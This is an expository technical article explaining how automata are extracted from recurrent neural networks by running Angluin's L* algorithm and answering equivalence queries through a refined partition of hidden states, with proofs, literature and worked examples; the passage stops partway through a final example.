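# Answering L* equivalence queries by refining a partition of a recurrent network's hidden states

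## Recurrent networks, automata and the equivalence query

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of real numbers after each symbol. With enough labelled examples, it can learn to sort words (finite strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet) into accepted and rejected ones, as a finite automaton does. But nobody can read the learned rule off the network's weights, and a perfect score on test data doesn't guarantee that the rule is the intended one. Automaton extraction is the attempt to recover the rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that people can inspect and standard algorithms can analyse.

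Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, treat extraction as a learning problem. They use Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, which learns an automaton by putting questions to a teacher, and make the trained network the teacher. L* needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given word is accepted, which is trivial to answer with the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every word, and most of their method is a procedure for dealing with this question. Extraction also found misclassified words for some networks that had 100% accuracy on both training and test data.

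### The network as a state machine

A recurrent acceptor consists of an initial hidden state h₀, an update function g and a classifier f. To classify a word σ₁σ₂…σₙ, the network computes h₁ = g(h₀, σ₁), then h₂ = g(h₁, σ₂), and so on to hₙ. It accepts the word if f(hₙ) = accept. The network's language is the set of words it accepts.

The oldest design, the Elman network, uses g(h, x) = tanh(Wˣx + Wʰh + b), where x is a vector encoding the symbol and training sets the matrices Wˣ and Wʰ and the vector b. The usual types today are the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the LSTM (long short-term memory). Both add gates, which control how much of the old vector the network keeps at each step. They are easier to train than the Elman network and handle long-range dependencies better. An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, a state vector and a memory vector. Weiss and colleagues concatenate the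 two and treat the result as one hidden state, and they do the same with the vectors of stacked layers.

A recurrent network's hidden state contains everything about the input so far that can affect the rest of the run. If two words lead to exactly the same hidden state vector, the network will classify them alike whenever the same continuation is added to both. In that sense, the vectors are the states of a deterministic automaton, though possibly an infinite one.

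### Finite automata and minimality

A DFA (deterministic finite automaton) has a start state, a transition function that gives one next state for each state and symbol, and an accepting or rejecting label on each state. The acceptor has the same three parts, but a DFA has only finitely many states. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its words.

*Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* (Reid and Cao, 2023) gives the example of words over {0, 1} with an even number of 1s. Two states, Even and Odd, are enough to recognize this language. Even is the start state and the only accepting state. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

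Two states of a DFA are equivalent if every continuation is either accepted from both or rejected from both. A continuation that is accepted from one and rejected from the other is a separating suffix. The empty word separates Even and Odd, since one is an accepting state and the other is not. A four-state DFA that counts the 1s modulo 4 and accepts at 0 and 2 has the same language as the DFA with states Even and Odd, but its states 0 and 2 are equivalent, and so are 1 and 3. Merging each pair gives back Even and Odd.

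A DFA is minimal when no DFA with fewer states has the same language. If every state can be reached by some word, the DFA is minimal exactly when no two states are equivalent.

The minimal DFA of a regular language is unique up to the names of its states. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) restates. Two words belong to the same group if, whatever suffix is appended to both, the resulting words are either both in the language or both outside it. The language is regular exactly when the number of groups is finite, and the groups are then the states of its minimal DFA. L* finds these groups through queries.

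### How L* learns

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L* as a dialogue between a learner and a teacher who knows a regular language. The learner may ask two things:

- A membership query names a word and asks whether the language contains it.
- An equivalence query presents a DFA, the hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the language. The teacher replies yes or gives a counterexample, meaning a word that the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

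Membership queries can't do the job alone, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers.

The learner keeps the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the entry is 1 if the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, since some suffix in the table separates them. The learner assumes that prefixes with equal rows lead to the same state until it finds evidence otherwise. The table also has rows for each prefix extended by one symbol, which supply the transitions.

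Before building a hypothesis, the learner checks that its table is closed and consistent, as Reid and Cao describe. The table is closed if the row of every extended prefix also occurs among the rows of the main prefixes. If one doesn't, some transition leads to a state missing from the table, and the learner promotes that extended prefix to a main one. The table is consistent if any two main prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows whenever the same symbol is appended to both. If they don't, the learner adds a new suffix to the table, formed by putting that symbol in front of the suffix on which the extended rows differ.

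The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct row among the main prefixes. The initial state is the row of the empty word, and the symbol a leads from the row of s to the row of sa. A state accepts if its entry under the empty suffix is 1. When the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the main prefixes and repairs the table again.

For the language of words with an even number of 1s, the L* table starts with the empty word as its only prefix and only suffix. The row for the extended prefix 1 contains a 0, while the row for the empty word contains a 1, so the table isn't closed. Adding 1 to the prefixes closes it, and the first hypothesis is correct.

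For a run that needs a counterexample, take a language from the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*: words over {a, b} in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The empty word, a and b all lie outside the language, so the first hypothesis is a single rejecting state. Suppose the teacher returns bbb. Now b, bb and bbb become main prefixes. The empty word, b and bb have equal rows, but a further b produces a word of the language only in the case of bb. The table is inconsistent, and b becomes a suffix. The same check then catches the empty word and b, which still have equal rows, and adds the suffix bb. That leaves these main rows:

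| Prefix | empty suffix | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bbb | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows differ, and the extended prefix bbbb has the same row as the empty word, so the count starts over. One counterexample has taken the hypothesis from one state to the correct four.

Reid and Cao show that if the minimal DFA has n states, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses, because each hypothesis has at least one more state than the last. The running time is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample, so a teacher that returns needlessly long counterexamples slows the learner.

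### The hypothesis is always minimal

Every hypothesis L* proposes is a minimal DFA, and this is its most important property for answering equivalence queries about a network. It follows from the theorem, given by Reid and Cao, that a closed and consistent table yields the smallest DFA that agrees with all the table's entries.

The L* variant in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, which adds just one prefix and one suffix per counterexample, lacks this property. On the language above, after the counterexample bbb, it proposes a DFA with two equivalent rejecting states. Its suffixes at that point are the empty word and bb, but not b. The DFA also rejects bbb, which contradicts a recorded answer. Angluin's table avoids this because whenever it contains a suffix, it also contains that suffix's shorter endings.

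If two words reach different states of a minimal hypothesis, they have a separating suffix, meaning that the hypothesis accepts one word and rejects the other when the suffix is appended to both. Running the network on the two extended words confirms or refutes this prediction.

Minimality also simplifies the comparison with a second automaton. Weiss and colleagues use the fact that a DFA has the same language as a minimal DFA exactly when each of its states corresponds to a single state in the minimal one, with matching start states, accept/reject labels and transitions. Several states may correspond to the same minimal state, but if one state corresponds to two different minimal states, the languages differ.

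### Why the equivalence query is hard for a network

Running the network once answers a membership query. An equivalence query concerns infinitely many words, so running the network on them one by one can produce a counterexample but can never confirm equivalence.

An algorithm can decide whether two DFAs are equivalent, even though there are infinitely many words, by searching the pairs of states that can occur as both read the same word. There are only finitely many such pairs, and Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, notes that this takes polynomial time. A recurrent network's hidden states are real-valued vectors, and longer words can keep producing new ones, so the network provides no such finite list to search.

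The network's language may not be regular. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the expressive power of recurrent networks depends on the architecture but generally goes beyond finite automata. Weiss and colleagues cite earlier findings that some architectures can count, so there may be no correct DFA. If there is none, L* with a perfect teacher would propose larger and larger hypotheses forever.

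Real computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so every network on real hardware recognizes a regular language. A network with D hidden coordinates of k bits each is equivalent to a DFA with 2^(kD) states (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*). But with only 100 coordinates of 32 bits, the bound is 2^3200, a 964-digit number of states, which is too many to search.

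In general, no algorithm can decide equivalence from a network's weights. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied language models, which are networks that assign each word a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. For those with a single hidden layer and the ReLU activation max(0, x), they proved that equivalence with a probabilistic finite automaton is undecidable, and that even deciding agreement on all words up to a given length is EXP-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time). For networks with any computable activation that define a probability distribution over words, they proved that an algorithm can decide whether some word's probability differs between network and automaton by more than a chosen amount, though the problem is NP-hard when restricted to words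 of bounded length.

The undecidability proof relies on a ReLU network's ability to simulate any Turing machine in its hidden state, which is possible because a rational number of unlimited precision can encode a whole stack of symbols. One coordinate of the hidden state stays at 0 until the machine halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect the output to that coordinate so that the network assigns weight 1/2^(n+1) to the word of n a's, for every n, if and only if the machine never halts. A one-state automaton assigns the same weights, so deciding whether it is equivalent to the network would solve the halting problem. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had already used the same technique to show that equivalence between two networks is undecidable.

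These theorems concern the weights that networks assign to words, whereas L* requires accept-or-reject answers. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give a more direct result, that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent classifier with ReLU and sigmoid activations accepts at least one word. Checking whether such a network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything is the same problem, so no teacher can answer every equivalence query correctly for that class. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open the equivalence between a DFA and the set of words whose weight reaches a threshold. However, they proved that one can't decide whether this set shares any word with a DFA's language, which seems to imply by the same argument that the equivalence is also undecidable for ReLU networks.

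The remaining option is to approximate the equivalence query. Fica and Otop observe that people who apply automata learning to smartcards or network protocols are in the same position and also only approximate the query. One way to do this is to test randomly drawn words.

Weiss and colleagues instead use the hidden states, by comparing two DFAs that approximate the network. One is the hypothesis from L*. The other is built from a partition of the space of hidden states, with each cell of the partition as a state, and it starts out very crude. When the two DFAs disagree on a word, exactly one of them is wrong about it, and running the network on the word shows which. If the hypothesis is wrong, the word goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the DFA built from the partition is wrong, the teacher refines the partition and starts the comparison again. When no disagreement is left, the teacher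 answers yes, although Weiss and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that the hypothesis is equivalent to the network.

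## From a partition of hidden states to a finite automaton

Weiss and colleagues converted a partition to a DFA using the method from Omlin and Giles's *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). A partition is a function p that assigns each hidden state h to a cell p(h), and the cells can have any shape. The resulting DFA is the abstraction of the network under p, and how closely it resembles the network depends on the partition.

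### Exploring the cells

Weiss and colleagues write the construction as a short loop that works through a waiting list of hidden states and builds a set of states, a set of accepting states and a table of transitions. These three start empty, and the waiting list starts with only the initial hidden state h₀.

1. If the waiting list is empty, stop. Otherwise take a hidden state h off the list and find its cell p(h).
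2. If p(h) is already a state of the DFA, discard h and go back to step 1.
3. If it isn't, add p(h) to the states, and mark it as accepting if the network's classifier accepts h.
4. For each symbol σ, run the network one step from h to get h′ = g(h, σ). Record a transition from p(h) to p(h′) on σ, and put h′ on the waiting list. Then go back to step 1.

The cell containing h₀ is the start state. The loop always ends, because each cell gets past step 2 only once. With m cells and s symbols, the network runs for at most m × s steps. Each cell the loop reaches gets exactly one transition per symbol, so the result is a DFA for any network and partition.

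The exploration can take hidden states off the list in any order. Omlin and Giles explored breadth-first, trying shorter words before longer ones. In their worked example, the network has two hidden coordinates between 0 and 1, and they cut each into three equal intervals, giving nine cells. The exploration reaches six of them. Minimising the resulting six-state DFA gives the smallest DFA for the words that don't contain three consecutive 0s.

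Omlin and Giles also observed that running a network on a large test set, especially one with long words, reaches many more cells than the exploration does. The exploration follows the network from only one hidden state per cell, while real runs pass through others.

### One hidden state per cell

The hidden state that first gets a cell past step 2 determines the cell's class and all its outgoing transitions. The trouble this can cause is easiest to see in an imaginary network with a single hidden coordinate, which correctly rejects every word containing 000:

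| Word read so far | Hidden state | Next, on 0 | Next, on 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, or ends in 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | accept |
| ends in exactly one 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | accept |
| ends in exactly two 0s | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | accept |
| contains 000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | reject |

(The first three rows cover only words without 000.)

A partition at 0.5 divides the range from 0 to 1 into two cells. The exploration starts at 0.1, and the two symbols lead to 0.3 and 0.1. Both lie in the lower cell, which is already a state, so the exploration stops. The abstraction has only one state, which is accepting, so it accepts every string, including 000.

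The error arises because 0.1 and 0.3 share a cell but move to different cells on the same symbol. Reading a 0 takes 0.1 to 0.3, in the lower cell, and takes 0.3 to 0.6, in the upper one. The exploration discards 0.3 without running the network from it, so the abstraction contains only the transition from 0.1. Three equal cells give the same wrong DFA, since 0.1 and 0.3 are both below one third. With four equal cells, each hidden state has its own cell and the abstraction is correct.

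An abstraction can also reject words that the network accepts, and which error it makes may depend on the order of exploration. Suppose a second network accepts the words that begin with a. Its hidden state starts at 0.1, which is rejecting, then moves to 0.7, which is accepting, if the first symbol is a, or to 0.9, which is rejecting, if it is b, and stays there. Cutting the range at 0.5 again puts both 0.7 and 0.9 in the upper cell. If exploration starts with a, 0.7 determines that cell's class, and the abstraction accepts every non-empty word. If it starts with b, 0.9 determines the class, and the abstraction rejects every word.

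Omlin and Giles knew that the order could change the extracted DFA, but considered the differences generally insignificant because minimisation merges equivalent states afterwards. Minimisation does remove the differences between DFAs that accept the same language, but the DFAs here accept different languages, so they still differ after minimisation.

An abstraction is guaranteed to classify every word as the network does if the partition meets two conditions on the network's reachable hidden states. Hidden states in the same cell must have the same class, and each symbol must take all of them to a single cell. By induction on word length, the abstraction is then always in the cell that contains the network's hidden state. These conditions can't be checked one hidden state at a time, as there may be infinitely many to check.

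### Why trained networks gather their hidden states

The construction would be of little use if hidden states were scattered at random. Omlin and Giles trained a network with four hidden coordinates on the language of strings that don't contain 000, and plotted its hidden states, which fell into clusters. They took the clusters to correspond to the states of the DFA the network had learned. Weiss and colleagues point out that treating a cluster as one state also assumes continuity, meaning that a small change in the current hidden state makes only a small change in the next.

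In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that small differences between hidden states can grow. He simulated a network of three tanh units, with no input, from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. For a network like this, making the cells smaller only delays the step at which states that began in the same cell produce different outputs.

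The objection is sound for chaotic networks, but a network that has learned a regular language well need not be chaotic. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts Casey's 1996 proof that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond with the language's automaton. Many trained networks do not learn that robustly. Omlin and Giles's networks with the most training data misclassified 0.84% of words of up to 15 symbols but 4.61% of random words of 100 symbols. Omlin and Giles attributed this to the increasing instability of the network's internal DFA on longer words.

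Marzouk offers smoothness as a reason clustering works. If a step of the network multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most some constant L, nearby states stay close when L is small. But if L were below 1 everywhere, all hidden states would converge as the network read the same continuation from each, and they would retain almost no information about the distant past. A network that has to distinguish Even from Odd on words of any length must therefore pull hidden states together within each cluster while keeping the clusters apart.

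van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed this gathering during training. Their task, streaming parity, is the Even and Odd automaton again, with Odd as the accepting state. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units and started from small random weights. They trained it on all sequences of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton at each epoch (pass through the training data). Each training sequence's hidden state became a state of the automaton, and two hidden states counted as one if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of all of them.

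The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, so the network had in effect memorised the data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network then generalised to sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, the two states matched on every possible future output.

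van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two nearby hidden states should produce the same outputs and one already does, moving the other towards it also corrects the other's outputs. In their simplified model of two such hidden states, the squared distance at the end of training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the target outputs of the two prefixes differ over the continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of those continuations. If the target outputs differ on any continuation, B is positive and so is the distance d. Otherwise, d² is the larger of A and 0. Two prefixes can therefore merge only if their target outputs agree on every continuation in the training data, there is enough data, and the initial weights are small enough.

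With too little data or larger initial weights, the network fitted the training data with a complete tree and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the hidden states have merged. Even the successful network's automaton had far more than two states, because hidden states for short sequences often failed to merge, but minimising it gave the expected two. The experiments covered only small tasks (parity and random automata of up to seven states), and the model includes only interactions between pairs of nearby hidden states.

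Training with noise seems to have a similar effect. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), all hidden states in a cluster moved to the same cluster on a given symbol, which is the second condition for a correct abstraction. Minimisation reduced one network's eight clusters to five states.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, on 1,350 Elman, LSTM and GRU networks trained on 59 regular languages. They ran each network alongside the minimal DFA of its language and labelled every hidden state with the DFA state reached by the same prefix. Given these labels, logistic regression, which draws flat boundaries, separated the hidden states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the hidden states nearly always encode the DFA state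 in a simple geometric form.

Finding the groups without labels was harder. Muškardin and colleagues used k-means, which sorts points into k clusters by their distance to the cluster centres. A cluster is pure if all its hidden states have the same label. Even with eight times as many clusters as the DFA had states, all the clusters were pure in just 58% of the networks. Impurity averaged 0.018 on a scale from 0 (pure clusters) to 1 (a uniform mixture of labels), but reached 0.67 in the worst network. Clusters became purer during training as accuracy rose. Extraction by clustering is therefore least dependable for networks that have learned their language poorly, which are the ones whose mistakes one would most like to find.

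### Fixing the partition in advance

Omlin and Giles cut each hidden coordinate into q equal intervals, a method known as quantisation. With D coordinates this gives q^D cells. Their main experiments used eight coordinates, so q = 2 gave 256 cells and q = 10 gave 100 million. A network with 100 coordinates has about 10^30 cells even at q = 2. The exploration only has to process the cells it reaches, but there can still be too many of these in networks of today's size. Quantisation also requires coordinates with a bounded range, which ReLU units don't have.

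To choose q, Omlin and Giles extracted DFAs with q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and kept the first that classified every training word correctly. In the imaginary network for words without 000, this rule rejects the DFAs for q = 2 and q = 3 as long as the training set has a word containing 000, and accepts the one for q = 4. But the rule can only check a finished DFA, and it doesn't identify the cell at fault. The only remedy is to divide every coordinate more finely, even where the cells were already good enough. The rule also accepts a wrong DFA if no training word exposes the error.

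Clustering adapts the cells to where the hidden states lie. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran the network on a set of words, recorded the hidden state after every symbol and applied k-means to these states. Each cell consists of the points closest to one of the k centres, so the number of cells no longer depends on the number of coordinates. To build the transitions, they counted how often each symbol led from one cluster to another, kept the most frequent destination and minimised the resulting automaton.

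Someone still has to choose k. If k is smaller than the number of states in the minimal DFA, the extracted DFA can't be correct. Even if k is somewhat larger, hidden states with different roles can end up in one cluster, and Wang and colleagues note that the same symbol then appears to lead from that cluster to two others. Marzouk repeats the usual advice to choose a large k and let minimisation remove the surplus states.

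Counting transitions reveals conflicts that the breadth-first search misses. Marzouk explains that the search stops at any cell it has already visited, whereas sampled words pass through many hidden states of the same cell. But a majority vote then discards the conflict. Suppose that k-means puts 0.1 and 0.3 in one cluster of the imaginary network, and 0.6 and 0.9 in another. On the symbol 0, the step from 0.1 to 0.3 stays in the lower cluster and the step from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves it. Since the network can reach 0.3 only from 0.1, steps that leave can never outnumber steps that stay. The vote therefore keeps the loop, except possibly in a tie, and the DFA again accepts every word.

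The method in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, which extracts automata that produce output words, splits states to resolve such conflicts. Quantisation and plain k-means have no step for this. According to Weiss and colleagues, people run these methods with several values of q or k and choose the best DFA by a rule of thumb, such as its agreement with the network on a test set. The hypothesis from L* makes it possible to test individual cells during the exploration.

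## Exploring the partition and the hypothesis in parallel

To answer an equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues build the abstraction cell by cell, as Omlin and Giles did, but follow each word through the hypothesis at the same time. They pair each hidden state they reach with the hypothesis state that the same word leads to. If the pairings are inconsistent, they stop and determine whether the hypothesis or the partition is at fault. They accept the hypothesis only if they complete the abstraction without finding an inconsistency.

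### Why each cell must match exactly one state

Suppose the abstraction and the hypothesis accept the same language, and let u and v be two words that lead to the same cell. For every suffix s, the abstraction either accepts both us and vs or rejects both, so the hypothesis does too. No suffix therefore separates the states that u and v reach in the hypothesis, and since the hypothesis is minimal, they must be the same state. The exploration adds only cells that some word reaches, so every cell matches exactly one state.

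The converse also holds. Suppose every cell has a matching state, and the start states, classes and transitions agree. Then, by induction on word length, every word leads the abstraction to some cell and the hypothesis to that cell's matching state. The cell and the state have the same class, so the two automata accept the same language.

Trying to build this matching during the exploration is therefore enough to compare the automata. They are equivalent if and only if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, at least one of them misrepresents the network.

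Several cells may match the same state, because the abstraction does not have to be minimal. If the abstraction counted 1s modulo 4 and the hypothesis had only the states Even and Odd, two cells would match each state. An unnecessarily fine partition makes the exploration longer, but the extra cells alone do not cause a conflict.

### The steps of the exploration

The check keeps four records:

- a waiting list of hidden states that it still has to process;
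- for each hidden state, its path, meaning the word that led to it;
- for each cell, its visitors, meaning all the hidden states that the exploration has found in it so far;
- for each cell, its hypothesis state, meaning the state the hypothesis was in when the exploration first entered the cell.

With a given partition, the exploration goes as follows.

1. Put the initial hidden state h₀ on the waiting list, with the empty word as its path. Record it as a visitor of its cell, and give that cell the hypothesis's start state.
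2. If the waiting list is empty, accept the hypothesis. Otherwise take a hidden state h off the list. Let w be its path, c its cell and q the hypothesis state of c.
3. If the network's class for h differs from the class of q, return w as a counterexample.
4. If c is already a state of the abstraction, go back to step 2. Otherwise add it, with the class of h.
5. For each symbol σ, run the network one step from h to get h′, find the cell c′ that contains h′, and move the hypothesis from q to its next state q′. If c′ has no hypothesis state yet, give it q′. If it has a different one, stop and resolve the conflict. Otherwise record h′ as a visitor of c′ with the path wσ, and put it on the waiting list. After the last symbol, go back to step 2.

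Like the plain exploration, the parallel exploration runs the network onward from only one hidden state per cell, so it needs no extra network steps except to resolve a conflict. When a hidden state lands in a known cell, Omlin and Giles's search discards it, while the parallel exploration first compares it with the hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues stress that these repeat visits are important, because a cell can acquire a second hypothesis state only when the exploration returns to it.

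They keep just one path per hidden state because they consider the probability of two words leading to exactly the same vector too low to matter in practice.

### Classification conflicts

A classification conflict occurs in step 3, when the network and the hypothesis disagree about the word w that the exploration has just followed. The paths of all visitors to a cell lead to the cell's hypothesis state, so the hypothesis reaches q on w. Since either the network or the hypothesis accepts w and the other rejects it, w is a counterexample, and the check returns it to L* without running the network again.

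The algorithm does not need to compare the cell's class with the state's class separately. The cell takes its class from the first hidden state that gets past step 4, and step 3 has already compared that hidden state with the hypothesis.

Because step 3 also covers repeat visits, the check can find a counterexample even when the abstraction and the hypothesis are equivalent. In the imaginary network for words without 000, the hidden state moves from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the network reads three 0s in a row. The first hypothesis from L* is a single accepting state, since the network accepts the empty word, 0 and 1. Suppose the partition has cuts at 0.2 and 0.45, so that 0.6 and 0.9 share the top cell. The exploration enters that cell at 0.6, which is accepting, and another 0 leads to 0.9 in the same cell. The abstraction has three accepting cells and accepts every word, as the hypothesis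 does, so comparing the two finished automata would find no difference. But 0.9 is also on the waiting list. When the check reaches it, the network rejects and the hypothesis accepts, so the check returns 000.

### Partition conflicts

A partition conflict occurs in step 5 when two words w₁ and w₂ lead to the same cell but to different hypothesis states q₁ and q₂. The abstraction and the hypothesis then can't be equivalent, but the conflict alone doesn't show which of them misrepresents the network. Determining this requires a word that the two classify differently.

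Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix s separates q₁ and q₂, so the hypothesis accepts exactly one of the words w₁s and w₂s. The abstraction is in the same cell after w₁ as after w₂, so it gives both words the same class and disagrees with the hypothesis on one of them.

Weiss and colleagues find s by a breadth-first search through pairs of hypothesis states, starting with (q₁, q₂). If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, the symbols read so far form s. If not, the search follows each symbol from both states and adds the resulting pairs to those it will examine, skipping any already examined. Because the search covers shorter words first, it finds a shortest separating suffix, and it does not need to run the network.

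The suffix is also short compared with the hypothesis. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that if any word separates two states of an n-state DFA, then a word of length at most n − 2 does. The bound follows from grouping the states so that two states share a group when no word of length at most i separates them. For i = 0 there are two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Each time i grows by one, either some group splits or the groups never change again. There can't be more than n groups, so at most n − 2 increases can split a group.

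Once it has s, the check runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. Suppose the hypothesis accepts w₁s and rejects w₂s. There are four possible outcomes:

| Network on w₁s | Network on w₂s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| accept | reject | the hypothesis is right about both words, so the cell must be split |
| accept | accept | w₂s is a counterexample |
| reject | reject | w₁s is a counterexample |
| reject | accept | both words are counterexamples |

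If the hypothesis is right about both w₁s and w₂s, the network classifies them differently, so no DFA that sends w₁ and w₂ to the same state can classify both correctly. The two hidden states must therefore go into different cells, and the check passes them to the refinement procedure, which draws a new boundary between them.

The network for words without 000 shows what the suffix contributes. With a single cut at 0.5, the hidden states 0.1 and 0.3 share the lower cell, so the plain exploration never ran the network onward from 0.3. Suppose L* now proposes the correct four-state DFA, with three accepting states for words ending in no 0, one 0 and two 0s, and a rejecting state for words that contain 000. Reading a 0 from the start takes the network to 0.3, which is still in the lower cell, but takes the hypothesis to the state for one final 0, so the empty word and the word 0 are in conflict.

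Both hypothesis states accept, so the empty suffix doesn't separate them. Reading a 1 takes both to the same state, so no suffix starting with 1 separates them either. Reading a 0 leads to the states for one and two final 0s, which both accept. Another 0 leads to the states for two final 0s and for 000, and only the first of these accepts. The shortest separating suffix is therefore 00, which is the longest a four-state DFA can require. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the hypothesis predicts, so the check splits 0.1 from 0.3. Plain exploration gives no reason to look two symbols beyond 0.3, but the hypothesis does, because it predicts the network's output there.

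### Testing all earlier visitors

The exploration may have reached many hidden states in the cell before a conflict arises. The paths to these states all lead to q₁ in the hypothesis, so the suffix s separates each path from w₂. Weiss and colleagues therefore test the network on w₂s and on every earlier path followed by s. Any word that the network and the hypothesis classify differently is a counterexample. If there is none, the network puts all the earlier paths followed by s in one class and w₂s in the other. This justifies separating the new hidden state from all the earlier ones in one refinement. In practice, Weiss and colleagues accept a split that separates it from only some of them, since a later exploration can trigger another split.

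The pseudocode that Weiss and colleagues print, unlike their description, tests only the earlier visitors' words and not w₂s. If w₂s is the only word the hypothesis gets wrong, the pseudocode misses the counterexample and splits the cell, although the network has given w₁s and w₂s the same class.

The pseudocode also checks for partition conflicts only in cells that have already passed step 4. If two hidden states enter a new cell while it is waiting to be processed, the later one's hypothesis state overwrites the earlier one's. This causes an error, for example, with the network that accepts the words beginning with a. From 0.1, its hidden state moves to 0.7 on a and to 0.9 on b, and a cut at 0.5 puts both in the upper cell. Suppose the hypothesis is the correct three-state DFA. It is in an accepting state after a and a rejecting state after b, so the upper cell ends up with the rejecting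 state. When the pseudocode takes 0.7 off the list, it compares the network's acceptance of a with that rejecting state and returns a as a counterexample, although the hypothesis also accepts a. L* would learn nothing from this word and propose the same DFA again.

The description avoids this problem because it fixes a cell's hypothesis state at the first visit and reports a conflict if a later visit arrives with a different state. The hypothesis state reached by b then conflicts with the one reached by a. The empty suffix separates the two states, and the network's outputs match both predictions, so the check splits the cell.

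### Why counterexamples come first

A partition conflict can reveal flaws in both the hypothesis and the partition. If the hypothesis accepts w₁s and rejects w₂s but the network does the opposite, the hypothesis misclassifies both strings. The cell is also too coarse, because it puts together two hidden states that the network separates. In this case, the check returns a counterexample and leaves the cell unchanged.

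Weiss and colleagues improve the hypothesis whenever possible because, if time runs out, they return the latest hypothesis and not the abstraction. They also considered returning the abstraction, but found it was often less accurate. They suspect this is because it doesn't look ahead as far as L* does with its suffixes. L* proposes a DFA only when all the prefixes leading to a state agree on every suffix in the table, whereas a cell's place in the abstraction depends on a single hidden state and its next steps.

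There is also a logical reason. When the hypothesis is wrong about exactly one of the two words, the network gives both the same class, so the suffix s is no evidence that the two hidden states belong in different cells. A split might separate hidden states that play the same role. Because the partition carries over from one equivalence query to the next, any unnecessary cell would slow down later explorations too.

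When a conflict yields several possible counterexamples, the implementation tests them from shortest to longest and returns the first that proves to be one. The pseudocode omits this ordering. In the conference version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues report that long counterexamples often made the hypothesis grow sharply without generalising well. Long counterexamples also require more membership queries, since L* adds every prefix to its table. A shorter counterexample than the one returned may still exist in a part of the network that the exploration hasn't reached.

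### Starting over after a split

A split changes which hidden states share a cell, so the records may no longer be valid. The check discards them and explores the new partition from h₀ with the same hypothesis. It repeats this until it finds a counterexample, accepts the hypothesis, or reaches a limit on time or the number of cells.

The exploration often does not have to restart after a cell is split. If the split moves only the newly arrived hidden state to a new cell and leaves all the hidden states that reached the cell earlier where they were, a fresh exploration would repeat the same steps up to the conflict. The implementation therefore only corrects the new hidden state's cell and continues. Weiss and colleagues report that this happens very often with their splitting method. A full restart is necessary when the split also separates the earlier hidden states from each other.

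### A worked example: the rotating hidden state

A hypothetical network over the one-letter alphabet {a} is small enough to follow through a complete extraction. Its hidden state is a point in the plane that starts at (1, 0), and each a rotates it by 120 degrees about the origin. The network accepts if the first coordinate exceeds 0.25. The point returns to (1, 0) every three letters, so the network accepts exactly the words whose length is divisible by 3.

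L* first queries the empty word, which the network accepts, and a, which it rejects, so the two need different states. It then queries aa to find where a leads from the second state. The network rejects aa too, so aa has the same row as a, and L* treats both words as leading to the same state. The first hypothesis therefore has an accepting start state S and a rejecting state T, and the symbol a leads from both states to T. This DFA accepts only the empty word, but the network also accepts aaa, which L* hasn't queried.

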